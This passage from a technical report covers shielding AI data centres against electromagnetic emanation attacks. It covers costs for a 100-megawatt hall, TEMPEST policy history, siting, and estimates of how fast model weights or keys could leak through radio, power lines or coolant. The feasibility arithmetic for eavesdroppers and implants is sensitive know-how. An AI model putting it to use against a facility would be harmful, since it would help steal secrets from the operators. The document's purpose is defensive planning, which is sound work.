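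Cabling also complicates the use of separate shielded enclosures. Fibre can leave an enclosure safely through narrow metal tubes, but at one cable per opening, 72 links would fill six panels like the one on the Model 5261-1. Copper links between enclosures would need filters, and filters fast enough for links between GPUs may not exist. If they don't, racks connected by copper would have to share an enclosure.

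Shielding racks in groups avoids much of this work. A 1-megawatt set of filters could supply five to ten current AI racks. At ten racks per enclosure, the site would need 55 enclosures, perhaps with two doors each, and technicians could work inside with the doors closed. A failed seal would expose ten racks instead of the whole hall. A sensor planted in one server could still pick up signals from the other racks in its group, though in a hall-sized enclosure it could pick up signals from any rack within range.

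### Protecting only the keys, the weights or the consoles

Key storage is the best candidate for separate protection. According to BSI's *Glossary*, cryptographic hardware generally has to meet the same emission requirements as Level A devices, which handle secret data closest to the boundary. The devices that hold a site's main keys typically draw a few hundred watts, so several would fit in a Model 5261-1, with fibre for their data connections. They also change far less often than GPUs. A developer could protect them this way at little cost even if it shielded nothing else. However, servers that receive a key to decrypt the weights could still leak it, so the key devices should do the decryption themselves where possible, or the developer should shield those servers too.

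Shielding the weight storage is less useful, and it is unnecessary if the storage holds only encrypted weights. Unencrypted weights may leak when the storage sends them to the GPUs, and a 5-terabyte model would fit on a few servers in a shielded rack. But the known attacks recover weights from the arithmetic in the GPU, which shielding the storage doesn't protect. It is simpler to encrypt the stored weights and shield the hardware that holds the keys.

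Certified products are a good fit for operator consoles. Screens are among the easier targets for an antenna, and researchers' offices are often closer to outsiders than the GPU hall is. A developer can buy certified PCs and monitors instead of shielding an office. If it has only a few sensitive workstations, a small shielded room may be better, because staff could change the equipment without losing an approval.

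None of these partial designs hides a training run or a model's structure. They suit a developer that mainly wants to protect keys and what appears on staff screens, and that has enough space around its GPU hall to accept the remaining leakage.

### New buildings, retrofits and shared sites

In a new building, the developer can put metal in the walls and plan the openings before anyone installs pipes or cables. A moderate shield around the whole hall, with a stronger enclosure for the keys, would suit a site that one company controls. If the developer also fears planted devices inside the hall, it could divide the hall into groups of racks. It should decide this early because each group needs its own power and cooling connections.

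An existing hall may protect less than it appears to. BSI warns that concrete, masonry and glass hardly weaken emissions and that only metal shields well. The operator should measure the building first, since steel cladding or a long distance to the fence may already give enough protection. If the building falls short, enclosing the groups of racks that use the most valuable model weights would disturb the rest of the site less than lining every wall.

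In a shared building, a shield around the whole hall does not protect tenants from one another. A tenant needs an enclosure around its own racks. With a neighbour 3 metres away, that enclosure would have to provide about 50 dB of attenuation to match the effect of 1,000 metres of distance. The landlord would also have to allow filters and new pipe connections at the enclosure's edge. Certified servers would avoid that negotiation, but no certified GPU server is on the market. A tenant whose landlord refuses should therefore keep only encrypted copies of its most valuable weights in the building and run those models elsewhere.

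## How is a megawatt-scale hall shielded, and what does it cost?

Builders can enclose a whole GPU hall in a welded steel box using ordinary construction methods, and most of the difficulty is in the openings. By the estimate below, shielding a new 100-megawatt hall would cost about $24 million, or 0.7% of the cost of the building and its GPUs. A difficult retrofit with duplicate power feeds and a month's delay could cost about $142 million, or 4%.

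The example throughout is a single hall that holds all 550 racks of a 100-megawatt site. It is 100 metres long, 50 metres wide and 8 metres high, so its floor, roof and walls total 12,400 square metres.

Most public knowledge about shielding whole buildings comes from protection against electromagnetic pulse (EMP), a burst of radio energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics. This knowledge also applies to keeping signals in, because a metal wall weakens a signal by about the same amount in both directions. The main US military building specification, *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Shielding* (2026) from NAVFAC, the Navy's construction command, calls for 100 dB of shielding against radio waves up to 1 GHz. CISA's *EMP Protection Resilience Guidelines* (2019) recommend at least 80 dB up to 10 GHz for the highest of their civilian protection levels.

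### Why the steel is the easy part

A radio wave that enters metal drives currents that use up its energy. The skin depth is the distance over which the field falls to 37% of its strength, a loss of 8.7 dB:

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{\pi f \mu}}.$$

Here $\rho$ is the metal's electrical resistivity, $\mu$ is its magnetic permeability and $f$ is the frequency. At 800 MHz, the skin depth of mild steel is about 7 micrometres, according to MIRI. A 1-millimetre sheet is therefore about 140 skin depths thick and absorbs more than 1,200 dB, far more than anyone could measure.

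The table applies the formula to other signals in the hall. It assumes steel is 200 times as permeable as air up to 1 MHz and no more permeable than air at 800 MHz.

| Signal | Frequency | Skin depth | Absorption in 1 mm of steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power pulse of a training run | 1 Hz | 14 mm | under 1 dB |
| Mains current | 60 Hz | 1.8 mm | 5 dB |
| Low radio frequencies | 10 kHz | 0.14 mm | 60 dB |
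| Voltage regulator | 1 MHz | 0.014 mm | over 600 dB |
| Memory clock | 800 MHz | 0.007 mm | over 1,200 dB |

Engineers choose thicker steel than this for practical reasons. In *Cost Assessment for Shielding of C3 Type Facilities* (1980), a study for the US Defense Nuclear Agency, IIT Research Institute set out to price shields of 30, 60 and 100 dB for military communications buildings. It found that thin sheets buckle when welded on site, so it specified steel 3 millimetres thick, which absorbs more than 100 dB at every frequency in the study. The same welded design therefore met all three levels. A developer that needs only 60 dB saves little unless it joins the sheets by a cheaper method than welding.

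### Seams and doors

Leakage through a crack depends more on the crack's length than its area, because the crack acts as an antenna. By a common rule of thumb, a slit of length $L$ attenuates a signal by only $20\log_{10}(\lambda/2L)$ dB, where $\lambda$ is the wavelength. At 2,565 MHz, the frequency at which Kraken reports leakage of weights, a 1-centimetre crack in a weld would attenuate a signal beside it by about 15 dB, regardless of the steel's thickness.

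Built from plates of 1.5 by 3 metres, the example hall would have about 12 kilometres of seams. NAVFAC requires a continuous weld along every seam. It also calls for welding at 10 to 32°C, in a building already closed to the weather. A separate NAVFAC specification covers demountable rooms, but only up to about 50 square metres.

The IIT institute also sketched a shield welded only around the cable entry. Workers would overlap thinner sheets, nail them to the concrete with a powder-charged gun, and spray the joints with molten zinc. This would cost about half as much as welding. Nobody had measured how well such a building would perform, and the institute doubted that the floor joints would survive heavy equipment.

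Steel also expands as it warms, by 2.4 centimetres over 100 metres for a 20°C rise. A large enclosure may therefore need expansion joints, which NAVFAC's specification does not cover.

Doors have to make metal contact around their entire edge and still open easily. In the usual design, a brass blade on the door slides between two rows of springy metal fingers in the frame. The fingers bend, break and collect dirt, so NAVFAC requires builders to supply spare sets. It also requires proof that the door design has survived 100,000 openings. A door opened 50 times a day would reach that number in five and a half years. Entrances have two doors with an interlock that lets only one open at a time.

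### Air vents

Air can pass through a shield that blocks radio waves if it flows through narrow metal tubes. A tube carries radio waves only above a certain frequency, called its cutoff, and a wave below the cutoff fades quickly along the tube. RF Essentials' *How do I design a waveguide below cutoff ventilation panel* gives the cutoff of a rectangular tube of width $a$ as

$$f_c = \frac{c}{2a},$$

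where $c$ is the speed of light. Well below this frequency, the tube provides about 27 dB of attenuation for each width of depth. A tube four times as deep as it is wide therefore provides about 109 dB.

A honeycomb panel packs thousands of such tubes together. One of NAVFAC's options has cells 3.17 millimetres wide and 12.7 millimetres deep. Their cutoff frequency is about 47 GHz, and the same formula gives about 107 dB of attenuation per cell at 10 GHz. The US military handbook *MIL-HDBK-419A* recommends honeycomb over wire mesh because mesh can restrict airflow too much and may shield poorly.

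NAVFAC also allows welded vents with openings up to 10 centimetres across, because EMP standards stop at 1 GHz. A round tube of that size has a cutoff of about 1.7 GHz, so the 2,565 MHz signal would pass through it. A developer buying an EMP shield therefore has to specify that it also block the frequencies GPUs emit.

Metal air ducts can carry currents to the shield and make it less effective. ETS-Lindgren's *EMI RFI Shielded Waveguide Air Vents* (2012) calls for a collar of rubber, canvas or wood between the duct and the vent.

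Liquid cooling makes a shielded hall far more practical because it reduces the vent area needed. Removing all 100 megawatts with air that warms by 12°C would require about 2,700 square metres of honeycomb vents at NAVFAC's rated air speed, more than the 2,400 square metres of wall in the example hall. If water carries the heat out instead, coolers inside the shield can recirculate the air, and the vents need to supply only fresh air for the staff.

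### Power lines

Any wire that crosses the shield can carry signals out, so each one needs a filter. A power filter uses coils to block high-frequency signals and capacitors to divert them into the metal wall, while letting the 60 Hz mains current through. A three-phase supply needs four filters, one for each phase wire and one for the neutral.

A 100-megawatt hall supplied at 480 volts draws about 120,000 amperes. A set of ETS-Lindgren's 1,200-ampere filters carries about 1 megawatt, so the hall would need at least 100 sets. NAVFAC advises using filters at only half their rating if the load distorts the smooth wave of the mains current, as computer power supplies can. That would double the number to 200. Two independent feeds, each able to carry the whole load, would double it again to 400.

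NAVFAC treats filters above 1,000 amperes as non-standard products that may need independent testing. It limits voltage drop to 2% and, where several filters share a load, requires the current in each to stay within 5% of the average.

Bringing power through the shield at a higher voltage could avoid most of this equipment. At 35,000 volts, the same load draws only about 1,650 amperes, and the transformers would be inside the shield. ETS-Lindgren lists its filters only up to 480 volts, so a developer would need a custom design.

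MIRI notes that commercial filters for TEMPEST use typically let low-frequency signals through, up into the kilohertz range. Malicious software or hardware could send about 10,000 bits per second through a 10 kHz gap if its signal were as strong as the noise on the line. Smoothing the load would hide the slower power swings of a training run but would not close this gap.

### Coolant, fibre and grounding

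A water-filled pipe is harder to shield than an air vent of the same size because radio waves travel about nine times slower in water than in air, which lowers the pipe's cutoff frequency by the same factor. NAVFAC therefore limits water openings to 1.34 centimetres across to keep the cutoff above 1.5 GHz, and requires them to be at least five diameters long. Large pipes have to split into many small tubes where they cross the wall.

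If the water warms by 10°C in the racks, removing 100 megawatts of heat takes about 2,400 litres per second. At a flow speed of 2 metres per second, that requires about 8,500 tubes for the incoming water and another 8,500 for the outgoing water. The pumps would have to work harder to push the water through these tubes.

Even these tubes have a cutoff below 1.7 and 2.6 GHz, the frequencies of some signals that researchers have used. Water absorbs these frequencies strongly. By a rough calculation, a metre of metal pipe filled with water at 45°C removes about 70 dB at 1.7 GHz and 150 dB at 2.6 GHz. A few metres of continuous metal pipe should therefore make up for the tubes' low cutoff, but the developer should measure the attenuation.

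Coolant also conducts electricity slightly. MIRI estimates that a hidden transmitter could send hundreds of thousands of bits per second through the water itself, and recommends grounding both the pipe and the water to the enclosure. NAVFAC requires plastic pipes and hoses to change to metal before they reach the wall, where the metal is welded to the shield all the way round. An unshielded building instead needs a plastic section in the pipe, because it has no metal wall to take the current.

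Optical fibre without metal strengthening is the easiest connection to bring through the shield because it needs no filter. NAVFAC recommends converting alarm and control lines to fibre too, partly because some fire alarm circuits report a fault when they run through a filter.

The currents that the filters divert need a purpose-built path to ground. NAVFAC requires builders to isolate the enclosure electrically from the surrounding building. A stray bolt or pipe that touches both could carry signals into the building's steel frame. One heavy connection to ground is enough for a small enclosure, but for a large facility NAVFAC recommends a ground plane, a conducting layer that keeps all the equipment at the same voltage.

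### Testing and upkeep

IEEE 299 is the usual civilian method for measuring a finished enclosure. Testers first record the signal between two antennas with no wall in the way, then repeat the measurement with one antenna inside the enclosure and the other outside. The difference in decibels is the attenuation. The standard covers 9 kHz to 18 GHz, so it includes the clock frequencies that military EMP tests leave out.

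Testing only at the end would be risky, because floor coverings and equipment would by then hide many of the seams. NAVFAC divides the work into three stages:

1. During construction, testers run a current at about 100 kHz through the steel and move a hand-held probe along every seam. Welders repair any point where the reading jumps by more than 10 dB.
2. When the shield is complete but still bare, testers measure its attenuation with antennas, at least every 3 metres along the joints and around every door, vent and filter.
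3. When the building is ready for use, they test it again to find any damage by other trades.

The probe test covers places that antennas cannot reach, such as a floor laid directly on the ground. The antenna test is still needed because a seam that blocks 100 kHz may leak at 1 GHz. The walls and roof of the example hall would have about 800 antenna positions on a 3-metre grid.

Once the hall is open, the doors need the most maintenance. The IIT institute planned weekly inspections, monthly cleaning and a full test every six months. It expected to replace the main entrance doors and the sliding equipment doors every five years, and the other doors after ten. Over 20 years, upkeep came to about a seventh of the total cost of the shield. NAVFAC requires filters to last at least 15 years.

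### An estimate for one hall

Recent government specifications give no prices, and makers of shielding rarely publish theirs. The IIT institute's study is old but unusually detailed, down to the hours of welding. The building in the study was 60 feet wide, 200 feet long and 20 feet high, and needed about 3,200 square metres of shielding. A welded shield for a new building cost slightly more than $1 million, including seven shielded doors, testing and 20 years of upkeep. Shielding an existing building cost one and a half to two times as much.

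US prices have risen a little more than fourfold since then, which brings the cost to about $1,300 per square metre for a new building and up to $2,600 for a retrofit. The institute's figure excludes filters. There seems to be no public price list for large filters, so the estimate here uses an assumed price of $50,000 to $150,000 for each set of four. MIRI's upper figure for everything around a roughly 1-megawatt group of racks is also $150,000.

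| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Welded shield of 12,400 m², with doors, testing and upkeep | $16 million | $32 million |
| Power filters | 100 sets, $5 million | 400 sets, $60 million |
| 17,000 coolant tubes, at an assumed $100 to $500 each | $2 million | $9 million |
| Vents, fibre ports and control lines (assumed) | $1 million | $4 million |
| Delay | none | one month, $37 million |
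| Total | $24 million | $142 million |
| Per megawatt | $0.24 million | $1.42 million |
| Share of total facility cost | 0.7% | 4.2% |

The facility cost here is $3.4 billion, made up of 550 racks at MIRI's figure of $4 million each and an assumed $12 million per megawatt for the building, power and cooling.

Delay could easily become the largest cost. If the racks lose their value evenly over five years, each idle month costs $37 million. In a new building, a developer can avoid this loss by finishing the shield before the racks arrive. In a running hall, workers would have to lay steel under all 550 racks, and a three-month shutdown would cost $110 million.

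The filters are the most uncertain part of the construction cost, because their price and the number needed could both vary widely. MIRI also had trouble pricing them because manufacturers build most of them to order and largely by hand. A developer planning a shielded site should get filter quotes first.

Figures from the EMP industry suggest that the low case may be too low. A document hosted by Best EMP Solutions reports two experts' estimates for protection planned before construction: 3 to 4% and 5 to 10% of the facility's cost. For retrofits, it gives 10 to 20% or even more than 30%. The example's building, power and cooling cost $1.2 billion, so 3 to 10% would be $36 million to $120 million. However, much of that $1.2 billion pays for generators and coolers that would stand outside the shield, so the percentages probably overstate the cost for an AI site.

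The IIT institute found that a shield cost twice as much as the unshielded building around it. Shielding looks cheap in an AI hall only because everything else in the hall costs so much, about $680,000 per square metre of floor in this example.

Shielding the racks in groups would not cost much more than shielding the whole hall. Suppose the operator puts ten racks in each of 55 enclosures measuring 6 by 6 by 4 metres. The enclosures would have a combined surface of about 9,200 square metres, less than that of the hall, and shielding them would cost $12 million at the same rate. Buying, maintaining and replacing their 110 doors would add about $9 million over 20 years. The enclosures would need roughly as many power filters as a single shielded hall, but more fibre ports and pipe connections.

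### A cheaper design with a different aim

In May 2026, MIRI's technical governance team estimated that protecting a group of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or 0.1 to 0.5% of the price of the racks. At that rate, protecting the example hall would cost $2.4 million to $10 million, well below the low case above.

MIRI's design serves a different purpose, which is to help inspectors enforce an international AI agreement against a data center's owner. The design tolerates a few thousand bits per second of hidden communication, which is too little to be useful for training and would take years to move a large model. That tolerance makes the protection much cheaper. The most a channel can carry is

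$$C = B\log_2(1+S/N),$$

where $B$ is its bandwidth and $S/N$ is the ratio of signal to noise. To hold a channel 1 GHz wide to 1,000 bits per second, the signal must be about 62 dB weaker than the noise. MIRI would achieve this partly with a thin metal enclosure and partly with jammers that add noise. Inspectors would also search for hidden transmitters, and sensors would listen for them.

A developer protecting secrets could not accept the same limit, because even a slow channel can leak an encryption key. Jamming also protects less against passive eavesdropping on a repeated computation, because the eavesdropper can average out random noise.

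The price is also preliminary. It came from a three-week study, covers only parts, not guards or inspections, and assumes mass production for data centers worldwide. The openings in the enclosure would be ducts with right-angle bends, some with honeycomb. MIRI chose this design because high-power cables, airflow and many fibre links would make it complicated to reach the 100 dB of shielding that some NSA 94-106 enclosures provide. It did not price a full enclosure of that kind.

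MIRI's figures suggest that metal is a small part of the cost of shielding. The steel for one enclosure of 68 square metres would cost $310 to $445 before cutting and assembly.

### Is shielding a whole data center practical?

Speakers in Bastille's webinar *AI Data Centers & The New Security Landscape* said that wrapping a data center in foil is impractical because seals degrade and utilities need openings. They considered physical shielding too expensive and recommended monitoring the radio spectrum instead. Bastille sells such monitoring, and the webinar's summary gives no cost figures.

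Existing buildings show that shielding is workable at lower power. ETS-Lindgren's *Public Utility* (2025) describes a shielded two-storey building in Cedar Park, Texas, with about 7,800 square metres of floor, more than the example hall. It has welded steel floors, walls of steel-clad panels, and shielded openings for air, water, fibre and generator exhaust. An independent team tested it after completion. Its filtered power supply is 6.5 megawatts, about a fifteenth of what the AI hall would need. There seems to be no public example of a shielded hall near 100 megawatts.

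For smaller groups of machines, ETS-Lindgren's *Red Edge Enclosure* (2026) describes a bolt-together enclosure that provides at least 80 dB of shielding up to 10 GHz and supports liquid cooling.

Seals degrade, as Bastille's speakers say, but the IIT institute's budget suggests that regular maintenance can deal with this at modest cost. An AI hall also changes far more often than a military communications building, which is a harder problem. Each new generation of racks may bring new pipes, cables and filters, and one badly fitted opening can make the shield much less effective. The operator would need someone with the authority to stop installers from drilling through the wall.

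Radio monitoring is a useful addition to shielding because it can find a hidden phone, an unauthorised hotspot or a transmitting implant. It cannot replace shielding against passive collection, because an eavesdropper who only listens sends no signal to detect.

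## How should a protection level be chosen, and how much can siting do?

A developer should study the site before buying shielding, because shielding a 100-megawatt hall costs tens of millions of dollars and some sites need much less than others. A few hundred metres of controlled land would make it very slow to recover model weights by radio from outside the fence. The same land does much less to hide a model's structure or the timing of a training run, and does nothing against a sensor inside the fence.

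### A review that may require nothing

In the US government, choosing a protection level starts with a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority (CTTA). According to *TEMPEST Countermeasures for Facilities* (1993), a CTTA is a government employee with at least three years of technical TEMPEST experience, including a year of evaluating working facilities. The instruction was issued by NSTISSC, the committee that set the rules for national security systems at the time, and the public text has many deletions.

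The CTTA first determines the site's inspectable space. The review must then cover at least six factors: the location, the volume of secret information, its sensitivity, how long it stays valuable, who controls the surroundings, and how strongly the equipment radiates. It can end with no countermeasures. If some are needed, the CTTA recommends the most cost-effective way to keep the signals within the inspectable space, and an official chosen by the head of the agency decides. NSA told agencies in its 1995 installation guide not to commit money until the CTTA agreed.

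A frontier AI site would score high on several of these factors. Its GPUs handle unencrypted weights day and night, and the weights of a deployed model can stay the same for months. How strongly its racks radiate is unknown.

The instruction grades foreign locations as high, medium or low threat. In a high-threat location, even equipment that handles only unclassified information gets a review. In a low-threat location, Top Secret sites get a review, but Secret sites get one only in certain cases, such as when they are within 200 metres of what appears to be an establishment of a country on a threat list. In 1995 the committee added its own list of countries able to use TEMPEST techniques against the US government. Readers later made out some of the redacted names, which appear to include France, Germany, Israel and Japan, all countries friendly to the United States.

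A 2004 instruction has since replaced the 1993 one, but location is still the first consideration. STIG Viewer's *TEMPEST Countermeasures* (2026), a copy of a Defense Department inspection checklist, applies TEMPEST considerations to all overseas locations but only to selected ones in the continental United States. Inspectors check that a CTTA made the assessment and that the site's risk assessment covers emanations.

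A private developer has no CTTA to consult, because the national rules are for agencies that own or operate national security systems, as the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) confirms. The company can follow the same method, but it would have to hire someone with the experience, and that person might not have access to the classified threat assessments.

### The 1986 audit and what changed

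In the early 1980s, military offices often skipped the review and bought protection. Richard Stilwell, a senior Defense Department official, wrote in the department's *TEMPEST Countermeasures Applied to Industry* (1984) that measures imposed on contractors often went far beyond national policy. He ruled out such measures for Confidential information, the lowest level of classification, and required a "clear and compelling" need at the next level, Secret.

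Congress's auditor, then called the General Accounting Office (GAO), visited 23 defence offices and installations and 23 contractors for its report *DOD TEMPEST Protection* (1986). GAO found that nobody knew the total cost of protection, though there were estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The Air Force thought protection added about 25% to the price of equipment, while industry sources said it could more than double the price. At four Air Force locations, TEMPEST officers required approved equipment for all classified computing without first checking whether it was necessary.

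Where people reviewed the need for a shielded enclosure, they saved money. One contractor had planned two enclosures, but a review found cheaper measures that worked, saving an estimated $800,000. An Air Force office told another contractor to build an enclosure. The contractor objected, and a specialist found that other measures costing about $90,000 would be enough.

GAO also found the opposite failure. An Air Force audit of 214 contractor systems showed that most were processing classified information without the required TEMPEST inspection. Some military offices assumed that the Defense Investigative Service set the requirements for contractors, but the service was responsible only for inspections, and its inspectors mostly lacked the expertise to do them.

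In February 1990 the Defense Department issued a classified directive that required an evaluation before the use of countermeasures above a certain cost. The directive also made the Defense Investigative Service responsible for monitoring the programme in industry. GAO marked its recommendations as implemented, but noted that different parts of the department could still set different requirements and that nobody could estimate the savings.

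The Joint Security Commission, a panel that reviewed US security rules in 1994, wanted to go much further. It recommended against TEMPEST measures inside the United States except in response to specific threat data, and then only with the approval of the agency's most senior official. Its chapter, reproduced in FAS's *Physical, Technical, and Procedural Security*, describes a building renovation whose cost rose from $1.5 million to $3 million, partly so that two secret American programmes could not pick up each other's signals. The commission reasoned that a foreign government would be unlikely to risk an operation that requires expertise, proximity and a lot of time in a place it did not control. Agencies that kept their protection answered that it discouraged attempts and that technical advances would make attacks easier.

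These reviews are good evidence that organisations waste money when they buy protection by habit, but weaker evidence that the threat was small. GAO did not examine overseas sites or the most closely held intelligence, where protection matters most. The commission relied partly on the absence of known attacks, and passive attacks are hard to detect.

### Questions for an AI site

A developer can take most of its siting questions from the *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist*, a form from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence for rooms that hold intelligence secrets (SCIFs). Applicants give the distance to the boundary in each compass direction. They mark any area within 100 metres that foreign nationals occupy or foreign companies control, if the room's staff cannot readily enter it. In a shared building, they name the occupants of the floors above and below and of any space behind a common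 wall. They also state whether the power comes from the host country or from an American-controlled generator, and describe each pipe, duct and wire that leaves the room.

Boeing (2004) also had its suppliers assess how likely it was that an outsider could pinpoint the exact hours of classified work. An eavesdropper can listen at any time to an AI site that runs around the clock.

The table applies the main questions to three examples. In July 2025 the US Energy Department selected Idaho National Laboratory and three of its other sites for AI data centers. One Wilshire is an office tower in downtown Los Angeles that houses equipment for many network and cloud companies. Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt project in Abu Dhabi that the Emirati company G42 announced in May 2025 with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners.

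| Question | Idaho National Laboratory | One Wilshire | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the land within 300 m? | Mostly the US government | Many owners, and the public on the streets | The campus developer and the Emirati state |
| Are there other tenants? | Possibly, on nearby plots | Yes, in the same building | Probably, elsewhere on the campus |
| Do others share the power or water? | Possibly | Yes | Probably |
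| Are there foreign-owned neighbours? | Unlikely | Hard to rule out | Yes, including the developer |
| Could the host government be an adversary? | No | No | Possibly, on some questions |

The Idaho site covers about 2,300 square kilometres, so a hall there could stand 5 kilometres from public land. In open air, a signal weakens by 24 dB more over 5 kilometres than over 300 metres. But a private developer would lease only a small part of the site, and a neighbour's construction crew could work just outside the developer's fence. Before counting the rest of the site as inspectable space, the developer should find out whether federal guards can search the neighbouring plots.

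A shared city building is the worst of the three for radio leakage, because a stranger can rent space a few metres away and the data center's lease gives its operator no legal authority to search the neighbours.

The campus in Abu Dhabi covers about 26 square kilometres, which leaves room to keep the public far from the halls. Its main problem is that the host government has authority over customs, the police and the electricity supply, and a local company is building the site. The same conditions let the Soviet Union put implants in American typewriters in Moscow. The Emirates are a partner of the United States, but allies also spy on each other, as Britain did when it read French embassy telegrams. A developer should therefore decide which models it would send to a foreign campus, as well as how far the hall should be from the fence.

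### What 300 metres is worth

In the Kraken experiment, researchers used 2 million traces to look for model weights with an antenna 1 metre from a gaming card. Moving the receiver to 300 metres costs $20\log_{10}300$, or about 50 dB. If the noise at the receiver stays the same, the number of traces needed rises in proportion to the lost power:

$$N = N_0 \times 10^{(L-G)/10}.$$

Here $N_0$ is the original number of traces, $L$ is the loss from distance and $G$ is the extra gain of a better antenna, both in decibels. Without a better antenna, the attacker needs 100,000 times as many traces, but 30 dB of extra gain reduces this to 100 times as many.

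| Receiver | Traces | Time at 17 per second | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m away | 2 million | 33 hours | 33 minutes |
| 300 m away, same antenna | 200 billion | about 370 years | about 6 years |
| 300 m away, 30 dB more gain | 200 million | about 4.5 months | about 2 days |

The slower rate is the one the BarraCUDA researchers achieved, and the faster one is an assumption. The other assumptions matter at least as much:

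- The signal weakens only with distance. Walls that take away another 20 dB would multiply the times at 300 metres by 100, so the 4.5 months would become about 37 years.
- The noise does not change. If most of the noise at 1 metre came from other circuits in the same GPU, it would fade with distance too, and the attacker would lose less than 50 dB.
- One GPU processes suitable inputs the whole time, the attacker knows those inputs, and the weights never change.
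- The attacker can line up the traces from outside the building.
- Two million traces are enough, although in the experiment they identified only one weight of three.

The gain of 30 dB is also generous. At the experiment's frequency of 2,565 MHz, a dish with that much gain is about 1.5 metres across. But the 30 dB in the formula is on top of the original antenna's gain. If that was 10 dB, the dish would need a gain of 40 dB and would be almost 5 metres across, although a wooden wall could hide it. The 1.5-metre dish would have a beam nearly 30 metres wide at the hall, so it would pick up many racks at once.

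Together, these conditions make 300 metres of controlled land a strong obstacle to stealing weights by radio, especially when combined with ordinary walls. But distance alone does not rule out the theft. In the faster cases in the table, an attacker with a large antenna and a way to record quickly would need days, if everything else went well.

Distance protects a model's structure much less, because the attack needs only one short recording. An antenna with 30 dB more gain extends the range about 32 times in open air. The 5 metres at which Xiao and colleagues could still identify most layers would become about 160 metres. For a rack of 72 GPUs working in step, the earlier estimate of 50 metres would become 1.6 kilometres. Both figures leave out walls and noise from other racks, but the second is large enough that a fence at 300 metres cannot be assumed to prevent the attack.

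The calculation also leaves out signals that travel along power lines and pipes, so a distant fence does little to hide when a training run starts.

### A sensor inside the fence

A receiver hidden 3 metres from the GPU loses only about 10 dB compared with the experiment's receiver. By the same calculation, it needs 18 million traces, which take 12 days to collect at the slower rate instead of centuries. A tenant behind a shared wall in a city building could have the same advantage without breaking in.

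The sensor could average its recordings on the spot instead of sending them all out, then store the result until someone collects it or send small amounts of data over the mobile network. Distance protects even less against an implant connected to a server's circuits, because the implant can read the signal at its source and transmit with as much power as its supply allows. A phone can reach a mast several kilometres away, so 300 metres of land would not stop it from connecting.

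Land can even give false confidence if the developer relaxes its controls on people and deliveries. A large site needs thousands of construction workers, and later a steady supply of replacement parts. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) describes a design exercise for an AI data center facing a state attacker. The resulting design had very few people on site, restricted physical deliveries and no network connection. Such a building would give an attacker few chances to place a sensor. Most commercial services could not run without a network, but a developer could restrict people and deliveries in the part of the site that holds its most valuable models.

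### Judge each site, or set a minimum?

The US government has argued for forty years over whether to judge each facility separately or require the same shielding everywhere. In November 2022, the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) ordered radio shielding for every wall, floor, ceiling, window and door of all sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), but withdrew the order four days later, according to Chance's *An Adamo security expert explains what the DIA RF memo says*. The U.S. Navy (2023) then required the same shielding in its own new SCIFs, and in existing ones when DIA updates their TEMPEST review, citing a technical threat that had grown over the previous five years.

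One reason to prefer a fixed minimum is a shortage of reviewers. Phil Chance, whose company advises on secure rooms, writes that he has worked on hundreds of projects but dealt directly with only one CTTA, and that the advice varies between projects. His company sells the alternative, but a Northrop Grumman employee representing industry raised similar concerns at a November 2024 meeting of the government's industrial security advisory committee (NISPPAC, 2024). The representative said the government had no common policy on TEMPEST and questioned whether it could find enough CTTAs.

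A fixed rule is also easier to plan for and to check. Navy planners have to include the results of the TEMPEST review in a project's scope and budget (Lynch and Heup, 2024, *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Special Access Program Facilities (SAPF)*), so a late review can hold up the whole design. A fixed rule would also reduce the conflict of interest when AI developers accredit themselves.

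However, a fixed minimum requires the same shielding for a hall in the desert as for one beside a foreign company's office. It may also be too weak where the threat is high. For example, the radio shielding in the standard SCIF wall is only foil between layers of drywall, according to In Compliance Magazine.

Fixed deadlines can change as well. In January 2025 the Director of National Intelligence ordered all such facilities to meet the current rules, ICD 705, by the end of 2028. In *Modernizing the Secure Area*, Fisher (2026), a facilities security manager at Honeywell, estimates that a compliant space costs several times as much as an ordinary office. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) warned that many existing rooms would need a complete rebuild, although it treated a new version of the rules as already in force. In May 2026 the government stopped requiring the compliance plans that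 companies had built around the 2028 date. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) reports that the 2021 version still applies, that a stricter one is coming, and that approval under the old rules will not exempt a room from the new ones.

Choosing the wrong protection level is expensive because shielding sits inside the walls. Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* explains that a room that fails its test may need its drywall removed to add foil, and that air ducts designed without radio-blocking sections can force a redesign. Josh Foerschler, an engineer, says a retrofit often means replacing the electrical and ventilation systems too, though it avoids the cost of connecting a new building to utilities.

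The cost estimates for the 100-megawatt example can be used to roughly compare the two mistakes. Shielding the new hall costs about $24 million in the low case. With the same prices for filters and pipes, a retrofit costs about $40 million, plus $37 million for each month the racks stand idle. If the retrofit takes one idle month, shielding at the start is cheaper on average when the chance of needing it later is above 31%. If it takes three, the threshold falls to 16%. Counting the value of anything that leaks before the retrofit would lower both thresholds.

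A developer that thinks the chance is lower can still prepare the building by laying the steel floor before the racks arrive, bringing pipes and cables through a few planned openings, and leaving room for filters. The floor makes up 5,000 of the hall's 12,400 square metres of shielding, so it would cost about $6.5 million at the same rate. Adding it later would force the operator to move all 550 racks.

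## How do emanations compare with other ways of stealing a frontier model?

Emanations are a poor way to steal a frontier model's weights, but a more plausible way to steal a key that unlocks them. An intruder with a stolen password or a dishonest employee could take a whole model in hours, while the known attacks that use emanations would need years at best. Keys and training methods are small enough that this slowness no longer matters, but their size also makes them easier to steal by other means.

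### Weights: the time to send them

Suppose malicious software in the hall has a covert channel that carries 5 kilobits per second, which is an assumed rate. For a model with 70 billion weights at 8 bits each, the transfer takes

$$\frac{70\times10^{9}\times 8}{5{,}000} \approx 1.1\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about three and a half years. A terabyte takes about 50 years and a 5-terabyte model about 250. The same 5 terabytes take 11 hours over a network connection of one gigabit per second, and they fit on a portable drive.

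To move 5 terabytes in a month, the channel would have to carry about 15 million bits per second. Purpose-built transmitters, such as the ultrasonic pair that sent data through steel, can reach that rate. That requirement rules out the slow channels that software creates using a server's own parts, but not a fast implant that someone has carried in.

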